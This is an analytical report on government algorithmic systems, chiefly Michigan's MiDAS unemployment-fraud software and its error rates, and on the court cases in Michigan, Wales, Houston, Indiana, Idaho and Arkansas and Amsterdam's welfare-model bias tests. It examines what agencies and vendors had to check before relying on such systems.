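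Some fraud findings came from ordinary software faults. *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a Detroit Free Press report in Government Technology, describes agency records and appeal decisions that the newspaper obtained. Some data had not transferred properly from the old mainframe, and MiDAS could not read forms that staff had scanned into a separate filing system. In April 2014 an administrative law judge hearing an appeal threw out a fraud finding and blamed a "glitch" in MiDAS. The claimant had truthfully reported quitting his job, and the agency's representative conceded that he had committed no fraud. The automated findings continued for another 15 months.

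### What 93%, 92% and 85% measure

The error rates that people quote for MiDAS divide by different sets of cases.

| Rate | What it counts | Cases | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | Fraud appeals in which the agency's finding did not stand as issued | Appeals covered by a February 2016 audit | Administrative law judges |
| 93% | Automated findings reversed in a first review, 2016 | 20,965 of 22,427 | The agency, with the US Department of Labor |
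| 85% | Automated findings reversed in the full review, 2017 | About 34,200 of 40,195 | The agency |
| 44% | Findings with some staff involvement reversed in the full review | About 9,900 of 22,589 | The agency |
| 70% | All findings reversed in the full review | 43,928 of 62,784 | The agency |

The 92% figure comes from the state's Auditor General. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reported that judges affirmed the agency in 8% of fraud appeals and reversed, dismissed, modified or sent back the rest. Cases sent back are not acquittals, and people who appeal may have stronger cases than people who don't.

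Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) attributed the 93% figure at the time to a review by the agency, working with the US Department of Labor. The review covered fewer than half of the 53,633 cases that the agency then said MiDAS had flagged. The figure is often credited to the Auditor General too, for instance in a published summary of the Sixth Circuit's appeal ruling in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019).

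The 85% rate is a better estimate for the automated findings than 93% because it covers nearly twice as many of them. MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017) gives the totals, which include only people who had not appealed. If the 22,427 cases in the first review were all part of this larger group, the agency must have reversed only about 74% of the others, so the 93% rate should not be applied to everyone. Kohl, a law professor who represented some of the claimants, does this in *Automated Stategraft* when she writes of over 60,000 findings with a 93% error rate. That would mean about 56,000 false findings, some 12,000 more than the agency reversed.

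The 62,784 findings concerned 49,910 people, an average of about 1.26 each. At that ratio, the 43,928 reversals would cover about 35,000 people, fewer than the 40,000 cited in many accounts.

A reversal means that the agency could not support its finding, but it does not show that the claimant was honest. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim report by the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency on the cases with staff involvement, states that staff had averaged a quarter's wages in 72% of the reversed cases. The US Department of Labor had since disallowed that method, so the agency reversed those cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often did not. Some of these claimants may have been working while they claimed benefits, but the agency had taken money from people without the evidence it needed.

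Only about 15% of the automated findings were upheld on review, compared with about 56% of those in which employees had been involved. This suggests that human involvement helped, although the two groups may have contained different kinds of case. The groups are also hard to separate. In the file of one claimant, Kristen Mendyk, the word "batch", which marked an automatic step, appeared beside changes made seconds apart between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m., but an agency witness said that an examiner had decided her case.

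### What auditors found

Auditors helped create the demand for MiDAS. Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* reports that, before the project, the Auditor General found that the agency may have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had failed to collect fraud penalties for more than three years. Bridge Michigan reports that auditors also thought staff were too hesitant to accuse people, and estimated possible overpayments at $158 million to $278 million over three years. These figures measured what the state lost by being too lenient and did not account for wrong accusations.

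The February 2016 audit, the Michigan Office of the Auditor General's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS)* (2016), produced the 92% figure and also covered access controls and the handling of appeals. It found that the queue of appeals had peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015. A second audit, in April 2016, found that the agency explained its accusations poorly and gathered too little information before making them, as FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reported. According to Undark, the auditors also counted more than 260,000 calls to the agency in one month of 2014, about 90% of which went unanswered. The agency had stopped the automated findings before these audits came out.

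In May 2022 the Michigan Office of the Auditor General examined the software again in *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System and Michigan Web Account Manager* (2022), which covered selected controls on MiDAS and on the website that claimants use. The unemployment agency later cited this audit as evidence that it could not change its systems quickly. WXYZ's *Audit finds Michigan unemployment agency did not always protect private tax information*, which appears to describe the same audit, lists the agency's promised remedies, including weekly checks that former users had lost their access and written approval for changes to the system. Records of who changed the system, and with whose approval, were also missing in the Horizon case.

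Auditors can start without a complaint and count appeals and unanswered calls across the whole caseload, and the audits showed how rarely the fraud accusations proved correct. A court considers only the people before it, and by 2023 the federal case was down to four claimants. But the lawyers in that case could question officials under oath and demand contracts, consultants' reports and individual files, and the litigation revealed why MiDAS treated claimants who did not respond as guilty.

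### What the state ordered

Michigan hired CSG Government Solutions, a Chicago consultancy, around February 2010. CSG studied how the agency detected fraud, helped write the tender and later ran the office that managed the project. The tender's stated top priority was to reduce operating costs. The tender required software that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention" and issue a decision when one or both parties had not answered a questionnaire. An acceptance test based on that requirement would have passed the software for making decisions in the way that later harmed people.

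In August 2011, FAST Enterprises, a software company, won the contract to adapt its standard product, GenTax, for the agency. FAST configured almost all of MiDAS and trained the staff. The price was about $47 million by most accounts. SAS Institute, an analytics company, was the third vendor and initially a defendant in the lawsuit, but by December 2020 FAST and CSG were the only vendors still defendants.

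CSG's advice was mixed. It told the agency to average earnings when neither the employer nor the claimant gave usable figures, and to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination". It also recommended that MiDAS propose decisions for an examiner to review, and that the questionnaire state plainly that it concerned fraud. The agency adopted the averaging and ignored the advice on the questionnaire. Examiner reviews would have been hard to staff, since the state cut more than 500 agency jobs in the budget its governor signed in 2013.

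The money collected made the system look successful. In the first quarter of operation the agency recovered $63 million in overpayments, twice as much as in the quarter before. Its penalty and interest fund grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review*, and legislators took $10 million of it to help balance the state budget. Part of that growth came from tougher fraud penalties the state adopted in 2011, not from MiDAS or false accusations. But the agency could keep the penalties that followed an unanswered questionnaire unless somebody challenged them, and the rising balance gave managers no reason to look for errors.

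Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the rules for finding fraud and that the agency did not take his advice. Sharon Moffett-Massey, the director from April 2014, said of MiDAS that "it did what we thought it was to do". She switched off the automated findings in August 2015, after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. A month later she was still arguing with the US Department of Labor, which had told her that an automated system was not allowed to make fraud findings. In November the department formally found that the practice broke federal rules.

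### Three lawsuits

| Case | Defendants | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Zynda | Agency officials | 2017 settlement: the state suspended collection and agreed to review the automated findings |
| Bauserman | The state and its agency | $20 million settlement, which a court approved in January 2024 |
| Cahoo | Three vendors and 19 agency employees | Last two officials immune, June 2023; claims against FAST and CSG then still pending |

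Zynda addressed the practice itself. Michigan also passed a law against fraud findings based solely on a mismatch found by a computer, and cut the maximum penalty from 400% to 100% of the overpayment. The full review of past cases led the agency to refund $20.8 million. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reported that prosecutors had already dropped criminal charges against 186 people.

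The plaintiffs in Bauserman sought compensation. A state appeals court dismissed the case, but in 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that they could seek damages from the state for violating its constitution. The settlement covered about 3,000 people and averaged roughly $6,700 each before any legal fees. It did not help everyone, and Kohl wrote in 2024 that the agency was still collecting from some people who had missed the 30-day deadline to appeal.

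Cahoo is the case relevant to vendors. It began in 2017 with twelve claims, including unreasonable seizure and unequal treatment. The one that remained alleged that the defendants had taken people's property without fair notice and a hearing. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Michigan, allowed that claim to proceed in 2019. Lawson later refused to let the claimants sue on behalf of everyone affected, and in March 2021 he dismissed three officials and one claimant.

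Two officials, Geskey and Moffett-Massey, won their appeal in the Sixth Circuit in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). The remaining claimants had stopped receiving benefits before MiDAS flagged them for fraud. The state took their tax refunds or wages months or years later, after sending notices that explained how to appeal. Earlier rulings on fair hearings mostly concerned governments that cut off current payments, so the judges held that the law had not clearly established that the officials' forms were inadequate, but did not decide whether the forms were unconstitutional.

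### Following the customer's orders

FAST and CSG had evidence for their argument that the state alone was responsible. The agency wrote the logic trees, and one of its managers testified that it had exclusive control over them. CSG's chief executive said his company had no power to set policy or judge whether it was legal.

In March 2021 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan rejected the companies' argument that the case should end before trial because they had followed the agency's orders. Judge Lawson ruled that following orders is no defence when a company has reason to question them. State law already required the agency to appoint representatives to examine claims, and software does not count as a representative. FAST had contracted to supply letter templates that met federal and state rules on delivery, and had proposed a system that would comply with unemployment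 law. Lawson thought it foreseeable that an agency that hired CSG as an expert adviser would take its advice. He had suggested in a December 2020 ruling that advice alone might not expose a consultant to a lawsuit, but CSG had also managed the project.

Lawson was reading disputed evidence in the claimants' favour, so this was not a finding of liability. He also thought FAST had a stronger argument than CSG that it had not caused the harm, because FAST may have had little control over the agency's policies. The Sixth Circuit's 2023 ruling did not affect the vendors' claims.

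Qualified immunity protects officials unless they broke clearly established law, but private companies cannot claim it. The officials who approved the rules have therefore left the case, while the companies that carried them out had to keep defending it. This gives vendors a reason to check that a customer's rules are legal, but so far a weak one, because the state paid both the refunds and the Bauserman settlement. A buyer can try to recover money from its vendor under their contract, as Indiana did, but Michigan's claimants had no contract to enforce.

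### The same vendor, and a replacement

Michigan kept MiDAS after 2015, with employees making the fraud decisions, and kept extending FAST's contract, including a $4.28 million extension in autumn 2019. During the pandemic in 2020, the system flagged 540,000 of 1.7 million claims, which froze payments for weeks or months. The state asked FAST for more than 150 changes. Steve Gray, who had exposed the false accusations as a claimants' lawyer and by then ran the agency, acknowledged that the agency was not well placed to replace FAST before the contract expired that August.

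By then MiDAS was also failing to stop or penalise some real fraud. In *Fraud and Investigation Activities* (2023), a response to a later audit, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency admitted that nobody had programmed MiDAS to impose the required fraud penalties on claims under the federal pandemic programmes. A programming change had also allowed some fraudulent claims to be paid in April and May 2020 before the fraud check ran. The agency blamed the system's age and its own dependence on the vendor.

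In November 2022 the agency chose Deloitte to build a replacement system at a price of about $78 million. Deloitte had also supplied the statistical method for the Dutch childcare model. Staff were still working on requirements and design in December 2023. Early in 2024 the agency's director, Julia Dale, aimed to have the new system running by 2025.

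## Court rulings on what an agency must check in a bought system

The companies behind Michigan's fraud system told a court that they had only followed the agency's orders. Agencies have made the opposite argument, that they had to rely on the vendor's assurances because the vendor kept its methods secret. Judges in England and Texas rejected the agencies' argument, but they required different things of the agencies.

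### Facial recognition in South Wales

South Wales Police began a trial of live facial recognition in April 2017. Cameras captured the faces of passers-by, and software called NeoFace Watch compared them with a watchlist of up to 2,000 people. Its maker, NEC, had trained it on a collection of faces. If the software reported a match, two people, at least one of them a police officer, had to agree before anyone approached the person. The system deleted the data of unmatched people almost immediately.

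Edward Bridges sued the force because the cameras had twice covered places where he was, in December 2017 and March 2018. He lost in a lower court but won in the Court of Appeal in August 2020, in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020). The part of the ruling that concerns buyers rests on section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, which requires public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. An authority must do this both before and after it adopts a policy, and it cannot delegate the duty. It must also obtain any relevant information it lacks. The duty covers how the authority reaches a decision, not what it decides, and requires only reasonable steps.

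Unlike the lower court, the Court of Appeal did not give weight to the human check, because people also misidentify strangers and because the check could not show whether the force's software was biased. The force also relied on a review by one of its constables, Dominic Edgell, who had seen no sign of bias in the alerts from mid-2017 to June 2018.

| | Alerts | Correct | False | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
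| Men | 188 | 64 | 124 | 34% |
| Women | 102 | 18 | 84 | 18% |
| All | 290 | 82 | 208 | 28% |

Alerts for women were right about half as often as alerts for men, partly because a number of the false alerts came from two people on the watchlist with very generic faces. The force's procedure allowed no more than one false alert in 1,000, presumably counted per face scanned. A system that scans 208,000 faces could give 208 false alerts and still meet that limit, even if most of its alerts were wrong.

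Edgell reported that 98.5% of people in the false alerts were white north Europeans, almost the same share as in the correct ones. Interpreting that figure required knowing who the cameras had scanned, but the force had deleted that data to protect privacy. Suppose the cameras had scanned 100,000 people and produced 205 false alerts for white people and three for others. If 10,000 of those scanned were not white, their risk of a false alert would be 0.03%, against 0.23% for white people. If only 500 were not white, their risk would be 0.6%, about three times that of white people.

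Paul Roberts, who ran NEC's facial recognition products, gave evidence that the training data contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities, but said its exact make-up was commercially sensitive. Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave evidence for Bridges, replied that this description was not enough to rule out bias. The judges declined to choose between them. They relied instead on the force's failure to try to satisfy itself about bias, directly or through an independent check, and noted that it had obtained Roberts's statement only because Bridges had sued. They accepted that NEC's secrecy might be understandable but held that it did not release the force from its own duty. They also thought that getting this information was, if anything, more important during a trial of the technology.

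The ruling did not require NEC to disclose its files. A buyer in the same position could commission a test on faces of known identity, sex and ethnicity, and compare error rates between groups without seeing the training data.

The judges noted that no evidence showed the software was biased. They did not say how large a difference between groups would be acceptable or what kind of test would satisfy the duty. Bridges received a declaration that the force had acted unlawfully, which was the only remedy the parties thought necessary. Part of the declaration concerned the force's own rules, not the vendor, because those rules left officers too free to choose whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras.

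Bridges also argued that the court should weigh the effect on everyone the cameras had scanned. The judges held that the effect on each passer-by was negligible and did not carry more weight because many people were affected. That reasoning may be right for a challenge to two particular deployments, but it would be a poor rule for a business case, where small costs from errors add up across a whole population.

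Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, describe the underlying question as whether the government or the person affected should have to test a government algorithm for discrimination. After the ruling, British authorities have to investigate possible discrimination before they act, but someone who alleges actual discrimination still has to bring a separate claim.

### Teacher scores in Houston

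The Houston Independent School District could not check its vendor's figures either. From 2011 to 2015 it rated teachers partly on scores from SAS, an analytics company that was later one of the original defendants in the Michigan suit. SAS compared the progress of a teacher's pupils on standardised tests with the state average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. Teachers with a result below −2 received the lowest of five ratings.

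Suppose two teachers' classes each fall four points short of the average, and the standard error is 1.9 for one teacher and 2.1 for the other. Dividing each shortfall by its standard error gives −2.1 and −1.9, and only the teacher with the smaller error gets the lowest rating.

In 2012 the district set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective and made low scores a reason not to renew a contract. It also assessed principals on whether the district met the goal. The teachers' union and nine teachers sued in 2014.

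In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas applied the constitutional guarantee of due process, which entitles people to a fair procedure before the state takes away a protected interest such as a contracted job. In the closest precedent, the government had dismissed two air traffic controllers for drug use. Their urine samples no longer existed, so they could not have them retested, and an appeals court overturned the dismissals.

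Smith thought the teachers' position was similar, and in one respect stronger, because a laboratory can verify a drug test if it still has the sample. SAS refused to show its algorithms to the district or the teachers, and the district admitted that it neither audited the scores nor paid anyone else to do so. The union's expert saw far more of the code than any teacher could but still failed to reproduce the scores. If a teacher found a mistake in the data, the district would not promptly correct the score, because a rerun would cost money and might change every other teacher's result. Smith's remedy for a secret algorithm that cannot meet the standard was to drop the policy without making the vendor disclose its secrets.

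This duty is weaker than the English one, which required South Wales Police to investigate the software whether or not anybody complained. A district could satisfy Smith without auditing anything, as long as a teacher facing dismissal had the means to check her own score.

Smith also defined accuracy narrowly, as whether SAS had used the right data and calculated the score correctly by its own method. He treated whether the score measured good teaching as a separate question, and the teachers lost on it. The Constitution requires only a rational connection between a policy and a legitimate goal, and the teachers' own expert had agreed that the scores were correlated with a teacher's effect on test results. Governments may therefore use what Smith called "blunt tools". A mis-specified objective will usually pass this test, because a poor measure of good teaching is still connected to it.

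The ruling only let the due process claim go forward. The district had ended its contract with SAS in 2016, and the parties settled in October 2017. The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement in practice ended dismissals based on such scores, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet Smith's standard. Education Week (2017) reported that the method put teachers of English learners and of high-achieving pupils at risk of lower scores, but no trial tested this.

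### Indiana and IBM: what the contract measured

Indiana's welfare agency sued IBM, its vendor, so the courts had to decide what IBM had promised. In December 2006 the state had signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM to replace interviews in local offices with call centres and online applications. The dispute was about processing and staffing and involved no learned model.

The contract's policy goals included complying with the law and making eligibility decisions efficiently, accurately and on time. Judges could use the goals to interpret unclear terms, but under another clause the goals could not "change or expand" IBM's obligations. Eight standards measured IBM's performance, including whether it kept to the schedule, attended meetings, reported on time, satisfied the state and tried to help the state achieve the policy goals.

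Some measures also carried financial penalties. The penalties for inaccurate processing were to apply only once the new system was running in every county, but it reached only 59 of 92. Some timeliness measures took effect earlier, by agreement. So throughout the rollout, IBM could owe penalties under these measures for slow decisions but not for wrong ones.

The state approved the expansion although problems had appeared immediately in the twelve pilot counties. In October 2008 a senior official gave IBM mostly nines and tens out of ten in a satisfaction survey. Five months later the state sent IBM a list of 36 problems, and IBM objected that the contract had no measure for many of them. Federal Medicaid officials then passed on reports of people wrongly losing coverage and of refusals that did not explain how to appeal. The state ended the contract in October 2009, effective that December.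 By then IBM had received $437 million.

IBM's most interesting defence, which the Indiana Court of Appeals recorded, was that the state's own design was doomed to fail. It also pointed to the recession, floods, a surge of applications for a new state health plan and the praise from officials. The courts disagreed for years:

| Ruling | Did IBM seriously breach the contract? | Result |
|---|---|---|
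| Trial court, 2012 | No | The state owed IBM about $52 million, plus $10.6 million in interest |
| Court of Appeals, 2014 | Yes | IBM kept $49.5 million in fees, and the state could claim damages |
| Supreme Court, 2016 | Yes, for different reasons | The trial court had to calculate the damages |
| Supreme Court, 2019 | Already decided | IBM owed the state about $78.2 million after deductions |

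The 2014 majority treated the policy goals as the core of the contract. The Indiana Lawyer's *Appeals court* quotes Chief Judge Nancy Vaidik's view that the contract was essentially about serving poor people in a way that complied with federal law. The Indiana Supreme Court's *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation* (2016) corrected this reasoning. Under the contract, the goals could not impose duties on IBM by themselves, but they counted indirectly because IBM's efforts to help achieve them were one of the eight standards. The court considered this along with the missed deadlines and the state's dissatisfaction, which IBM's executives had conceded was reasonable.

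The judges rejected IBM's other defences based on the contract. Paying penalties for delays did not excuse them, because the state had kept its right to terminate. IBM had never used the contract's procedures for reporting floods or requesting recession-related changes. On the design, the court repeated the appeals judges' remark that IBM would presumably not have signed if it had thought the plan unworkable.

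A vendor can therefore be held responsible for a policy goal, but only to the extent that the performance standards include it. Indiana could also rely on its vendor's missed deadlines. An agency would have a much harder case if its contract measured only speed and its vendor was fast but often wrong.

The Indiana Supreme Court's *International Business Machines Corporation v. State of Indiana* (2019) upheld damages of $128 million. The trial court had deducted from this $40 million for subcontracts the state had taken over, $9.5 million for equipment and a small sum for extra work. In October the Indiana Supreme Court partly revised its ruling on interest in its *Amended Order* (2019).

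Justice Geoffrey Slaughter dissented on who should pay for the replacement. Almost all the damages, $125 million, covered the extra cost of a hybrid system that brought caseworkers back into local offices. Slaughter argued that the state had never bought that system from IBM, so the award left it better off than if IBM had fulfilled the contract. He would have applied the contract's $3 million cap for indirect losses, and he predicted that future vendors would refuse state work or charge more for the risk. His objection is persuasive if IBM was right about the original design, because much of the extra cost would then have come from the state's own mistake. Either way, none of the damages went to the people who had wrongly lost benefits.

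### Idaho's budget formula

Idaho's health department built its own formula, instead of buying one, to set annual care budgets for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities who lived at home or in the community. A contractor's assessor filled in a form about each person's needs, and the software converted the answers into a dollar amount. For one woman, it started from a constant of $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and continued through the other answers. The department had derived these amounts from past records, so the formula was a very simple learned model.

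After many budgets fell in 2011, participants sued. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016) shows how little of the data survived:

| Stage | Records |
|---|---|
| Participant records from 2009 and 2010 | 3,512 |
| Left after the department discarded plainly wrong ones | About 2,200 |
| Loaded into the statistical software | 998 |
| Usable for building the formula | 733 |

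The department had found Medicaid numbers that matched nothing in its systems, and one annual budget of $24 million. It lost 79% of its original 3,512 records. Judge Lynn Winmill put the loss at 66% of the original sample, but that percentage is based on the 2,200 records.

The department defended the formula by arguing that 733 records were still a statistically significant sample. Winmill replied that so many known errors pointed to unknown ones and to poor quality control. The department's argument is also weak because a large sample reduces random error but does not help if records are missing for a reason. One region was substantially under-represented, probably because its database had changed. If people there had different needs, the formula would have missed those needs however many records remained from other regions.

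The department itself estimated that 10% to 15% of participants, roughly 360 to 540 people, would get an inadequate budget. It countered that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed. Winmill pointed out that both could be true, because an average doesn't show whether some people got too little. Before the department abolished a form of human review, 62% of the budgets that went through it rose. That was a strong reason to look further, though it isn't the formula's error rate, since people with bad budgets were probably more likely to ask for a review. The department knew that it should recalculate the formula every year but never did, and it never counted how many people received too little.

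Winmill held that the formula was so unreliable that it deprived people of benefits arbitrarily, which violated due process. He ordered the department to work with the participants' lawyers on a plan to improve the formula and test it regularly. He also required a usable appeals process. Participants had not been allowed to use the booklet behind their scores as evidence because its publisher held the copyright. A few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars, and Winmill ruled that the risk of error outweighed the publisher's interest. In June, the *Partial Declaratory Judgment* (US District Court for the District of Idaho, 2016) gave people the right to inspect and copy information about their budgets. According to the participants' lawyer in Courthouse News, the state had refused to show anyone the formula until they sued.

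The Houston teachers could not persuade a judge to examine whether their scores measured the right thing, but the Idaho participants won on the quality of the formula. The rulings most likely differed because Idaho officials could say what an adequate care budget was and admitted that the formula would not give one to hundreds of people. Nobody in Houston had an agreed measure of good teaching to compare with the scores.

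### Coding errors in Arkansas

Arkansas made a similar change in 2016. It replaced nurses' judgement with a fixed-rule algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people received through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The method came from interRAI, a non-profit coalition of health researchers, and a vendor wrote the software. People challenging the change alleged that it had cut their hours by an average of 43%, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, the 2017 case in which the state supreme court upheld a temporary order against the cuts.

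The legal aid lawyers who sued discovered why some of the cuts were so severe. The Markup (2020) reported that the vendor had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which lowered the hours of hundreds of people. The state would probably have found this software error before launch if it had run the program on a few patients with each condition and compared the results with the hours the written method gave.

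The courts stopped the algorithm on other grounds. After a trial in October 2016, a federal judge found that the state had not given an adequate written explanation for a reduction in care hours, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*. In May 2018 a state judge, Wendell Griffen, barred the algorithm because the department had not given the public proper notice of the rule introducing it. The newspaper's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018) reported that legislators approved an emergency rule the same week. The state supreme court later overturned a contempt order in the case. In a dissent quoted by the newspaper, the chief justice accused the department of getting around Griffen's order by going to the legislature.

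A procedural win may change little, because the agency can fix the procedure and keep the formula. Arkansas eventually replaced the algorithm in 2019. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by lawyers for the people affected, states that the new system found 30% of participants ineligible for any care and that many lost it before they could appeal. The state paid $460,000 to settle a lawsuit over these cuts and agreed to change its process, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas (2023).

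### Michigan and Nebraska

The problem extends to Medicaid eligibility. Deloitte has run Michigan's eligibility system since 2006, under contracts worth roughly $768 million, according to WNYC's *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people*. The article describes a disabled woman who was denied Medicaid by the state after she lost her private insurance. Her lawyer got the decision reversed and blamed an IT error. No court has tested this explanation, which covers only one case.

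Legal aid groups in Nebraska are challenging an assessment system that they say uses an algorithm to cut home care for people with developmental disabilities, according to the National Health Law Program's *Nebraskan with Disabilities, Backed by Four Nonprofits, Sues State*. News From The States quoted a mother whose adult daughter's funding fell when the state moved to an interRAI assessment. Similar tools can produce different results depending on how a state converts the answers into funding, so the Arkansas coding errors are not evidence of a fault in Nebraska's system.

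### What judges did not have to decide

Rulings came years after the systems went live, and usually left a technical question open.

| System | In use from | Main ruling | Question left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Wales facial recognition | April 2017 | August 2020 | Whether the software was biased |
| Houston teacher scores | 2011–12 | May 2017 | Whether any particular score was wrong |
| Idaho care budgets | 2011 | March 2016 | How to correct the formula |
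| Arkansas home care | January 2016 | May 2018 | How much care the coding errors cost people |

Judges rule on the claims that lawyers bring, and lawyers tend to choose the claim that is easiest to prove. Reading the letter is enough to show that a notice is missing, but showing that a formula is wrong takes experts and data that the agency or its vendor holds. A list of court defeats will therefore make bad letters look more common, relative to bad formulas, than they were. The Horizon trial is an exception, because the judge had a set of agreed questions to answer about the software itself.

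As with the Horizon trial, these lawsuits needed someone to pay for them. Before the Idaho case was over, Winmill awarded the participants' lawyers $400,234 in fees for four years of work. The Houston teachers had a union and the Arkansas patients had legal aid. People who each lose a little money, or who never learn that software made the decision, are much less likely to sue.

Litigation can delay the testing that would resolve the dispute. An Idaho manager testified that the department had always intended to test its formula regularly, but that lawyers had advised it to stop during the case. A 2016 settlement required a new system. According to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the state had still not put a fair one in place when the court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up the work.

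## Systems tested before launch, and tests that were cancelled or misread

Lawyers advised Idaho officials to stop testing their care-budget formula while people were suing over it. Other governments planned tests before launch. Researchers cannot learn which checks work by studying only failures, because when a check stops a bad system, nobody is harmed and there is usually no inquiry. Comparing what happened to each project's tests is more useful.

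| Project | Test | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, Smart Check | Bias tests, then a live pilot | Stopped the project |
| Rotterdam, welfare fraud model | Wrote a bias test but did not run it | Used the model from 2017 to 2021 |
| England, 2020 exam grades | Tried the method on 2019 results | Used it nationally, then dropped it within days |
| Canada, Phoenix payroll | Planned a pilot | Cancelled the pilot and launched |

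Amsterdam and Rotterdam used machine learning. England's exam regulator used a fixed calculation on past results, and Phoenix applied fixed payroll rules.

### Amsterdam's bias tests

A caseworker in Amsterdam reads each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to a city official's figures in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

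In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that analysed the system, found in internal documents that the city wanted to investigate fewer applicants and reject a higher share of those it investigated. It also wanted to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and do better than its caseworkers. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection. Under these goals, unlike Robodebt's savings target, a needless investigation was a failure.

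The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. It chose a type of model that lets staff see how much each input adds to a score. The 15 inputs included the applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and number of registered addresses, but not gender, nationality or age. A score above 0.56 sent the application to an investigator. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged about 7% of people on welfare. The city admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation.

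To test for bias, the city had to define it. The original model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants show how much the definition matters:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose to equalise the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The model was harder on Dutch applicants by the fourth measure.

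The percentages imply that 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones counted as worth investigating. In the notation of the earlier fraud detector, a group receives (1 − *b*)*f* wrong flags for every *bc* right ones. If *c* and *f* are the same for both groups but *b* differs, the share of flags that are wrong must differ too. No test can remove that conflict, so somebody has to choose which measure to equalise. The gap between 60% and 47% is also uncertain, because it depends on the judgement of the city's investigators.

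For the first test, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Specialists reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city also measured its caseworkers' bias, which agencies rarely do.

| More likely to be wrongly flagged | Caseworkers | Original model | Corrected model, live pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| By nationality | Dutch | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Dutch |
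| By sex | Women | Men, by 14% | Women, by 22% |

The original model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The team knew the city would cancel the project unless they could correct this, so they reweighted the training data. They gave investigation-worthy cases more weight if the applicant had a Western nationality and less if not, and did the reverse for the other cases.

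The correction weakened the link between nationality and error that the model had learned, and the gap between nationalities almost disappeared. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents, and the correction made this disparity worse. The city had not tested whether the model treated parents differently.

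### The live pilot

From June to August 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the corrected model, and its flags could now lead to investigations. The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model also increased the number of people sent to investigators and was no better than caseworkers at picking applications that warranted investigation.

The two published accounts disagree about whether the city could compare the model directly with caseworkers. Pulitzer Center says a person reviewed the same applications as the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer make a direct comparison. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the comparison relies on the caseworkers' earlier results, and the mix of applicants may have changed since.

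The city could have predicted part of the deterioration. Among Dutch applicants in the first table, the original model flagged 44% of the applications that deserved investigation and 26% of those that didn't, and 60% of its flags were correct. If only 7% of applications deserved investigation, about 11% of its flags would be correct at the same rates. Lighthouse Reports thought the city could have fixed the excess of flags by raising the threshold, but found the reversed bias harder to explain.

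Chance may account for some of it. Suppose, using invented counts, that the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women, a gap of about 22%. Even if the model treated the sexes alike, a gap at least that large would appear about 15% of the time, so a three-month pilot might not settle the question. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing, which would have given a firmer answer but exposed more applicants to the model.

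The team had decided in advance to judge the pilot on fairness and accuracy, and the model failed on both. Several staff still wanted to continue, so the pilot ended only when Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs in the city government, made a political decision to stop it in late November 2023. He later told the city council that it would have been very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city put the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with Deloitte.

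### Whether the aim was wrong

On one reading, the checks succeeded. The city looked for bias, tried to correct it, tested the correction on live cases and gave up when the correction failed. It lost about half a million euros and never applied the model to its whole caseload.

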